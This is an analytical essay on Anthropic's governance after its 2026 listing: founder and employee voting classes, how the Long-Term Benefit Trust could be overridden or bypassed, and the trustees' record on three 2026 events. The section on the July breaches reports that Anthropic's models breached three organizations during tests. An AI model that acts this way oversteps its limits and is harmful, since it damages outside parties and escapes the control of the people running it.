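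After the S-1 appeared, Mowshowitz wrote that the founders, "with the employees", can overrule the Trust. The S-1's cover page is consistent with this but does not confirm it, because it does not list the "certain limited matters" on which Class E can vote and gives no figure for the vote needed to change or end the Class T rights. According to Libnanews, the final prospectus sets separate conditions for amending those rights.

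Separate conditions matter because under an ordinary majority rule, the founders could carry the stockholder vote alone with their 50.1%. Their own Class A shares, about 1.70 billion by Financial Express's figures, add to this. The total number of Class A shares has to be estimated. Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) values the company at about $1.5 trillion, which at $83 a share implies roughly 18.1 billion shares of all kinds, including those that employees have yet to receive. Alphabet, Google's parent company, holds 1.79 billion non-voting shares, or 32% of that class, so the class has about 5.6 billion shares.

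Class A shares ≈ 18.1 billion − 5.6 billion = 12.5 billion

Founders' share of Class A ≈ 1.70 ÷ 12.5 ≈ 14%

Founders' general vote ≈ 50.1% + (14% × 49.9%) ≈ 57%

The next table shows what the founders would need under four hypothetical rules. The middle two carry over the old pooled percentages, and the last is the simplest rule that fits Mowshowitz's description.

| Possible rule for changing Class T rights | What the founders would need besides Class F | Could Class A holders block it? |
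|---|---|---|
| Majority of the general vote | Nothing | No |
| 75% of the general vote | About half of Class A | Yes, with just over half of Class A |
| 85% of the general vote | About 70% of Class A | Yes, with just over 30% of Class A |
| Separate majorities of Class F and Class E | More than half of the employees' votes | No |

If the founders voted all their Class A shares in favor, they would need about 42% of the remaining Class A votes to reach 75% of the general vote, or 65% to reach 85%. The rule might also combine the classes differently, for example by counting Class E and Class A together.

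Mowshowitz's claim is plausible, since a class for employees that votes only on limited matters needs some purpose, and protecting or overriding the Trust is an obvious one. But his sentence could make the founders seem more powerful than they are. If the last row is right, half of the employees' votes would be enough to stop the founders from overruling the Trust.

Having to amend the charter is a further obstacle. The board must still propose any amendment, unless the new charter lets a stockholder vote end the Class T rights directly. Four Trust directors on a board of seven could refuse. If the Trust had left one seat empty, a 3–3 vote would normally defeat the proposal. But under the charter in force in September 2026, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie if he had no conflict of interest. He would have trouble showing that, because ending the Trust would expand the founders'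 control of the board. If the new charter kept the old requirement for approval by 75% of the board, his extra vote would make no difference.

If founders and employees now hold the override, Anthropic has moved it from investors to insiders. Preferred investors previously had to agree in the separate votes, and they could often block a pooled vote. Public investors might now have no say, and Amazon and Google still have none while they keep their non-voting shares. If either company sold those shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they would generally convert to Class A, giving the buyer votes.

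This makes it harder for investors to abolish the Trust over lost profits. It protects the Trust less from management, because the founders include the chief executive and president, whom a Trust-elected board might want to dismiss, and the employees work for them. Employees also own ordinary shares, so some of the people who hold the override still gain when the share price rises.

Employees have good reasons to protect the Trust, since many joined Anthropic because of its mission and some know more about its models than the directors do. But in 2023, OpenAI's staff helped bring back the chief executive its board had dismissed. In a similar dispute at Anthropic, employees might side with the founders against the trustees, whom few of them would know. Their vote would be a better check if it were secret and managers could not influence who received Class E stock, but neither condition has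 been confirmed.

### Four founders decide, unless they are divided

Any four of the seven founders can normally direct the Class F share. Together, four founders own only about 5% of Anthropic's shares, but they can decide how 50.1% of the general vote is cast.

According to Libnanews, some decisions inside Founder LLC require more than a simple majority, but it does not list them. If ending the Trust is one of them and requires five votes, three founders could prevent it. If a simple majority is enough, four founders would be needed to prevent it.

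Seven founders who all vote yes or no cannot tie. But they could split 3–3 if one abstained or left. The Class F vote then generally follows the Class A votes cast, provided enough Class A holders take part. If 60% of Class A votes are cast and 90% of those favor a proposal, the result as a share of all general voting power is:

Class A: 60% × 90% × 49.9% ≈ 27%

Class F: 90% × 50.1% ≈ 45%

Total in favor ≈ 72%

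In this example, votes from 54% of Class A produce 72% of the general vote, because the Class F share follows only the votes cast. The proposal would pass if it needed a majority but fail if it needed 75%.

An abstaining founder could therefore help to end the Trust. Suppose three founders wanted to end it and three wanted to keep it. If the seventh voted to keep it, the whole Class F share would count against the proposal, which could not then win a majority of the general vote. If the seventh abstained, Class A holders would decide how the Class F share was voted. This assumes that Founder LLC's usual rule applies to votes on the Trust, which is unconfirmed.

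The founders' role could also end while the Trust continues. Libnanews reports that after the 90 days with fewer than three founders, a further 450 days pass before Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment, about 18 months in all. The share can also end in other ways, for example if Founder LLC dissolves.

Class A holders would then decide general stockholder matters. It is unconfirmed whose consent would replace the founders' in a vote on the Trust. If no other consent were required, employees might be able to override the Trust on their own. If Class A holders' consent were required, ordinary investors would regain some of the power that the 2026 structure may have taken from them, just when the Trust had become the most powerful party in electing directors.

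### If the Class T share ends or changes hands

Ending the Class T share would not by itself remove the board seats that the Trust fills. If those seats became ordinary seats while the Class F share existed, the founders' 50.1% would let them choose all seven directors instead of three. The founders therefore have the most to gain from abolishing the Trust, so the employees' consent matters if the rules require it.

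If the Class F share were already gone, Class A holders would choose the directors instead. Investors would control Anthropic much as they control most other listed companies, except that the directors would still have to balance profit with the public benefit.

According to the Reuters report that KSL published, Anthropic's filing addresses the loss of the Class T stock to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". That aim is reasonable, because Delaware might change its trust law or a court might find a fault in the Trust, and Anthropic would then need some way to fill the seats. But "circumstances change" could also describe an ordinary disagreement with the trustees. The protection therefore depends on who decides that circumstances have changed and what vote they need.

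Giving the Class T share to a new holder could be less noticeable than abolishing the Trust. Anthropic could still accurately tell investors that the holder of that share elects a majority of the board. The public benefit provisions would still bind the directors, but the new holder could replace directors who took them seriously.

The trustees cannot sell the share. A strong transfer rule would also stop others from transferring it unless the recipient was bound by the Trust's purpose and independent of Anthropic. The Reuters account mentions no such condition.

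### Could a merger or a move to another state avoid the rules?

A merger could eliminate Anthropic's Class T stock without an amendment to its terms, because Anthropic could become part of another company whose charter has no such stock. Delaware courts treat mergers separately from amendments, so a rule that protects a class only against amendments may not protect it in a merger. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court gave preferred stockholders a separate vote because their charter covered changes "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The Trust's protection in a merger could therefore depend on whether Anthropic's charter has similar wording.

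*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes several protections for the Class T stock in the old charter and calls them good, but does not assess whether they were complete. It is unconfirmed whether the old or new protections cover mergers.

A merger normally needs approval from the board and from a majority of the outstanding voting stock. Founder LLC's 50.1% is enough for the stockholder vote, but the Trust's directors could refuse to approve the merger, even at a high price. The danger to the Trust is that directors may think the merger is good for Anthropic and accept losing the Trust.

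Anthropic could also convert into a corporation of another state. Under Delaware's default rules, this too needs approval from the board and the holders of a majority of the voting stock. The Trust would still exist as a Delaware trust, but another state's law would govern the rights attached to its share, and the new charter might reduce those rights. A well-drafted rule would require the trustees' consent to a conversion on the same terms as their consent to an amendment.

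Anthropic could leave the Trust's rights unchanged but transfer its models and researchers to a new company that the Trust did not oversee. The trustees would then control the board of an almost empty company. A sale of nearly all the assets would need approval from the board and the stockholders, but smaller transfers might need only the board's approval or even only management's. The trustees could learn of a large transfer through the Trust's right to notice of major actions, and the Trust's directors could try to block it. A gradual transfer would be harder for them to notice.

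The founders could also drop Anthropic's public benefit status if the board agreed. Since 2020, Delaware has let a public benefit corporation do this with an ordinary charter amendment unless its charter requires more. The Trust would keep its share, but the directors it elects would lose much of their legal freedom to put the public ahead of stockholders.

### Does an unused override still matter?

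An override can influence trustees who never face one. Suppose they are considering a director who would improve safety but whom the founders strongly oppose. Call the benefit of electing the director *B*, the loss if the Trust were abolished *L*, and the chance of a successful override *p*. If an override would also remove the director, electing that person is worthwhile when:

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*

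which is the same as *p* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*).

If the trustees think losing the Trust would be ten times as bad as losing the director, they should act only if the chance of an override is below about 9%. If the immediate decision matters as much as the Trust's future, they should act if the chance is below 50%. The possibility of an override therefore discourages trustees more in moderate disputes than in emergencies.

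Emergencies matter most, but trustees who give way in every moderate dispute may have helped to choose a board that won't act in one. They may also have taught the founders to expect no resistance. Outsiders would see little evidence of the trustees' caution, since they can't tell whether the trustees were afraid to elect a particular director or never wanted to.

The designers wanted the trustees to be somewhat cautious. Nobody outside the Trust can vote them out, but trustees who know they can be overruled should think harder before using a power that could damage a large company. However, the threat of an override discourages justified decisions as well as reckless ones. It would discourage fewer justified decisions if overrides were limited to misconduct, or if they required a published reason and a waiting period.

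The threat of an override also depends on the consequences for the people who use it. Since the listing, Anthropic has had to disclose charter amendments to investors, generally within four business days unless it has already described them in the documents for a stockholder vote. Abolishing the Trust during a safety dispute would draw attention from journalists, regulators and customers, and employees who wanted to keep the Trust might leave. These consequences make an override unlikely in most disputes, but they are less severe if Anthropic can weaken the Trust through an obscure change to the Trust Agreement.

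The trustees may also be able to act before an override is complete. If they can still elect directors in writing without a meeting, they could fill an empty seat within days, while an override that needed votes from thousands of employees would probably take weeks. The new director could then join the others in refusing to propose a charter amendment. The trustees lose part of this defense if they leave the seat empty.

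## Has the Trust visibly constrained Anthropic?

It is unconfirmed whether the trustees have ever opposed, delayed or changed one of Anthropic's decisions. They are confirmed only to have appointed directors and new trustees. Published accounts of three contested events in 2026 show only what the trustees could have done.

| Event | Trustees' formal role | What is unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| February: Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | The board had to consult them | What they advised, and whether it changed anything |
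| July: Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organizations | They could ask for information | When they learned of the breaches, and how they responded |
| September to November: the founders gain 50.1% of general votes | Weakening the Trust's own rights took their consent or a stockholder supermajority | Whether they bargained, and why they agreed if they did |

### The pause pledge

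In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ended the company's promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, told TIME that "unilateral commitments" made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

The old pledge already had an exception, but according to GovAI, in 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer close to causing a global catastrophe. From the second version, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if others were careless, but now it starts from looser ones and tightens them if others do the same or if it has a clear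 lead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still provides for delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has the risk under control. "Highly capable" currently means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless competitor, when commercial pressure to skip safeguards would be greatest.

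The board had to consult the trustees about the change. Their advice is not publicly known, and Anthropic did not mention the Trust in its long announcement.

The board's vote is better documented. Slashdot's summary describes it as unanimous, so Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, the two directors Anthropic had said the Trust elected, apparently voted in favor. If both had opposed the change, they would have lost 3–2 on a board of five, or 4–2 if Chris Liddell had already joined. But by then the Trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board. If the trustees had filled all of their seats, the directors they chose could have rejected the new policy.

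Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes "a board member" as writing that the company should avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The attribution is probably a mistake. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, used almost the same phrase in his post about it, and he was not one of Anthropic's known directors. If a director did write it, it would be a rare public explanation from a member of the board.

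An independent trustee could reasonably have supported the change. GovAI's reviewers disliked it at first but came to see it as the best of three options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind when it paused, or kept the pledge and relied on the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its models added. The third option was to drop the pledge openly and publish more about its reasoning. The reviewers had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they noted that it kept its existing safeguards.

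They also named promises that Anthropic could easily have made in exchange, such as minimum spending on its safety goals, or board approval before deploying any model above a set level of capability, which would have given the Trust's directors a vote on those releases. The trustees had good options if they wanted something in return for their support, but it is unconfirmed whether they asked for any of them.

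Version 3.0 gave the trustees some new powers. It required their approval for Risk Reports in which marginal risk plays a major role. All other reports needed approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then had to inform the board and the Trust. Version 3.0 also let the trustees declare a published report "significantly redacted", which was one of the two conditions for compulsory outside review. The policy's text gives that judgment to the Trust as well as to the board and the two executives, although GovAI's summary leaves it to Anthropic.

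In April, Version 3.2 extended the trustees' role in external review. The trustees may have bargained for these powers, or management may have offered them to soften criticism. The public record fits both explanations.

That same week, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until Friday to loosen the company's safeguards or risk losing a $200 million contract, according to *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026). A source said Anthropic would not give way on AI-controlled weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It was unclear whether the ultimatum and the new policy were connected. Outsiders have no basis for crediting or blaming the trustees for Anthropic's decisions to drop one safety commitment and defend two others.

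### The July breaches

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests. Unlike a disputed release, this case involved harm from the testing itself. The trustees have no known right to approve such tests, so their oversight here has to be judged by how soon they found out and what they did next.

The Responsible Scaling Policy may not have helped the trustees much. According to GovAI, version 3.0 removed references to cyber operations, which earlier versions had treated only as a capability to keep assessing. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to promptly notify the board if it confirms both an employee's report of a breach of the policy and a material safety risk, but it does not require Anthropic to notify the Trust. It is unconfirmed whether later versions changed either point.

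The trustees could still have heard about the breaches from a director, in a briefing, or by asking for the test records. If they knew before the public did, they could have pressed for quick warnings to the affected organizations or asked directors to suspend similar tests. If they learned from the news, their information rights did not keep them informed when they needed to know.

Cuéllar's move to Anthropic in August would also have disrupted any inquiry by the trustees. If they had begun one in July, they would have lost one of their four members within weeks to the company they were examining.

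The Standard reported that Anthropic's board had a safety and risk committee by October. If the board created it because the trustees demanded better supervision after the breaches, that would be a sign of the trustees' influence. But a company preparing to go public has other reasons to set up such a committee, and neither the date nor the origin of this one is confirmed.

### The founders' voting share

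The trustees had more leverage over the 2026 share restructuring than over the other two events, and they probably agreed to whatever changes it made to the Trust's own rights. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied Anthropic's structure, said in DT Next's *Corporate experiment* that the changes had "watered down" the Trust's authority but did not "fundamentally change the governance of the company".

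The article reports that a founder-controlled board committee can help overrule one of the Trust's four appointments. This supports Head Topics' account of the seventh board seat, though the two may share a source. Fried's judgments are compatible if the Trust still chooses three directors alone and needs cooperation only for the fourth. How much this need for cooperation matters depends on whether the committee ever refuses.

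In late September, Reuters saw an early draft of the filing that gave the founders 50.1% of the general vote and let the Trust elect four of seven directors, according to The Straits Times. The S-1 that Anthropic filed in October kept the founders' percentage and the Trust's majority. This limited comparison of the main terms gives no evidence that the trustees gained or lost power in the final month of negotiations.

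Any bargaining probably took place earlier. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* says Anthropic first filed confidentially in June. US regulators generally require a company to publish its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Comparing those drafts could show when the founders' share and any limit on the Trust's fourth seat first appeared, but not who asked for them.

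The trustees had a respectable reason to accept the founders' share, because it mostly took votes from investors. Without it, stockholders with no commitment to Anthropic's mission might have chosen three directors. The filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". A founder can lose their place in Founder LLC by leaving the company or selling too many shares, or can be removed for "cause". A trustee who feared investors more than founders could have seen the new structure as added protection.

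The founders include the executives whom the Trust is supposed to help oversee. Glenn Davis, who heads the Council of Institutional Investors, a group that represents pension funds, told DT Next that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves". He was comparing the founders with shareholders. His remark goes too far if the trustees are willing to use their board majority, but is otherwise about right.

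### What the trustees say in public

Several of the trustees' public statements accompanied new appointments. According to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*, Cuéllar credited Anthropic's leaders with a "genuine commitment to thinking deeply about the societal implications of their work" when he joined in January 2026. Shah said the Trust needed people who understood AI's effect on the balance of power between nations. Bernanke said in July that how AI turns out would depend partly on "the institutions we build around it". Such remarks about why a person is suitable or why oversight matters are normal when an appointment is announced.

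Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives the trustees a better platform. The company assesses its own progress in the report, and its president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The report ends with about two pages of commentary from the Trust. Anthropic plans to publish it annually, which would give the trustees a yearly chance to name a decision they disagreed with. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic can edit what they write.

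### Why silence is weak evidence

A working overseer may settle disputes in private, because managers give way more easily when they won't be publicly embarrassed. Managers may also drop a plan because they expect the trustees to object. Since the listing, a trustee who revealed an argument about an unreleased model might also break a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders would also see no disputes if the trustees were captive to management, or if they were independent but agreed with it.

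Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the Trust is a working overseer or a captive one. Suppose also that a working overseer would have had a 20% chance of a public clash with Anthropic by now, and a captive one 2%. The numbers are invented. After seeing no clash, the observer should revise the chance that the Trust works to:

0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.98) ≈ 45%

Silence has barely changed the estimate. A public clash would have raised it to about 91%:

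0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.02) ≈ 91%

The absence of public disputes between the trustees and Anthropic would be stronger evidence that the Trust is ineffective if such disputes usually became public. If an effective overseer had a 70% chance of a visible clash, seeing none would lower the estimated probability that the Trust is effective to about 23%. Anthropic could therefore make the trustees' silence more informative by publishing their objections or reporting each year how many they raised.

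Publicly visible actions are better evidence than the absence of a public quarrel. The trustees left a board seat unfilled for more than a year after they could have appointed a majority of the board, and this counts against them more. In their favor, the Responsible Scaling Policy gave them new powers in 2026. A published review that the trustees had requested, or a trustee's resignation with stated reasons, would be stronger evidence than either.

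### What OpenAI's board could not do

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had more direct power over their chief executive than Anthropic's trustees have over Anthropic's. They could dismiss Sam Altman themselves, owed investors no duty to increase profits, and faced no stockholder vote. They dismissed him that month, but he returned to the job five days later.

The directors kept their formal powers throughout, but they could not keep the company running without its staff. Most employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, which had offered them jobs. The crisis also put the value of employees' equity at risk, in a company worth more than $80 billion. If the staff had left, the directors would have controlled an organization with few people to build or study its models, so their best remaining choice was to negotiate.

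| | OpenAI, November 2023 | Anthropic after its listing |
|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The nonprofit's directors | A board majority, which the Trust influences through elections |
| Duty to stockholders | None | Directors balance it with the public benefit |
| Formal power of the executives | Altman had one of six board seats and lost it | Founders decide who fills three of seven seats |
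| Main outside partners | Microsoft, ready to hire the staff | Amazon and Google, without general votes |
| Employees' shares | Private and hard to sell | Publicly traded |
| Who replaces directors who resign | The board itself | The Trust, for Class T seats |

The comparison holds best for employees and business partners, who could put much the same pressure on Anthropic's board. With public trading, a falling share price would show everyone the cost of the dispute within hours. Employees could also leave more easily, because those free to sell their shares would not have to wait for a private sale.

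Anthropic's founders would start from a stronger position than Altman did. If the board dismissed one of them, the other six could still use their votes. The trustees would also have to act through directors, and if they needed to replace some first, management would have warning and time to rally the staff.

The trustees have one advantage that OpenAI's directors lacked. If Class T directors resigned under pressure, as two of OpenAI's directors did, the Trust would choose their replacements and could continue the dispute.

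The reasons for a dismissal would also matter. OpenAI's board gave employees little explanation for firing Altman, which made it easy for them to side with him. Anthropic's staff might support directors who could show them evidence that a planned release was dangerous, but directors would find it much harder to win that support in a disagreement about general strategy.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, later argued in The Economist that companies' self-regulation would prove unenforceable under "the pressure of immense profit incentives", and they wanted governments to play an active role. They were defending their own decision, but they also had the unusual experience of holding formal power that failed in practice. Their argument applies to the Trust because the Trust also depends on people inside the company accepting its decisions.

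### Anthropic's case for stability

Anthropic responded to the OpenAI crisis by stressing that the Trust had little power to disrupt the company. In December 2023, a spokesperson said that the Trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even after it had appointed three of five directors (TheWrap, *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*). The statement was accurate but omitted that those three directors could dismiss the chief executive.

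Dario Amodei told TIME in 2024 that Anthropic's "checks and balances" made a crisis like OpenAI's much less likely. Stability matters for safety because a lab in turmoil can't test its models properly, and OpenAI's staff nearly moved to a larger company outside the nonprofit's control. Customers who build on Claude also need to know that the company will keep operating. It makes sense for the trustees to change the board gradually and reserve dismissal for a serious failure.

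The same reassurance can weaken the Trust, because managers who believe the trustees will never cause an upheaval have less reason to listen to them. An overseer needs to be predictable in ordinary disputes and credible when it threatens to act in an extreme one. Anthropic's public statements have mostly supported the Trust's predictability.

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor and former OpenAI policy adviser who spoke with Anthropic as it designed the Trust, agreed in an interview with TheWrap that "stability is a key" aim. But when asked whether the Altman crisis could happen at Anthropic, she said yes. The Trust could elect only one director at the time, so a dismissal has since become legally easier.

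Investors seem less concerned. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, told DT Next that investment managers called him before the offering but rarely asked about the company's governance. They would presumably have asked more if they had thought the trustees might soon overrule Anthropic's leaders. Underwood himself expected Anthropic to choose safety over money when the two conflicted. Corporate governance specialists were more cautious. The Council of Institutional Investors said it would "wait and see", and Douglas Chia of Rutgers Law School called the structure "an interesting experiment".

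### The November pause

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei wrote that safety and security measures needed to keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had given up its general promise to pause nine months earlier.

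The pause is good evidence that a listed Anthropic can still put safety ahead of sales. Anthropic had shown restraint before, by limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity skills. The pause is much weaker evidence about the Trust, because a company whose founders worry about AI will sometimes hold back without being forced to. The trustees' role is unconfirmed, and they may have demanded the pause, supported it or heard about it afterward.

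The end of the pause could reveal more. If Anthropic resumes releases mainly because competitors have equally dangerous models, it will be arguing from marginal risk. The trustees would then have to approve the Risk Report, if the rule introduced in February is still in force. Anthropic has promised to publish these reports every three to six months, so a long delay would be hard to hide.
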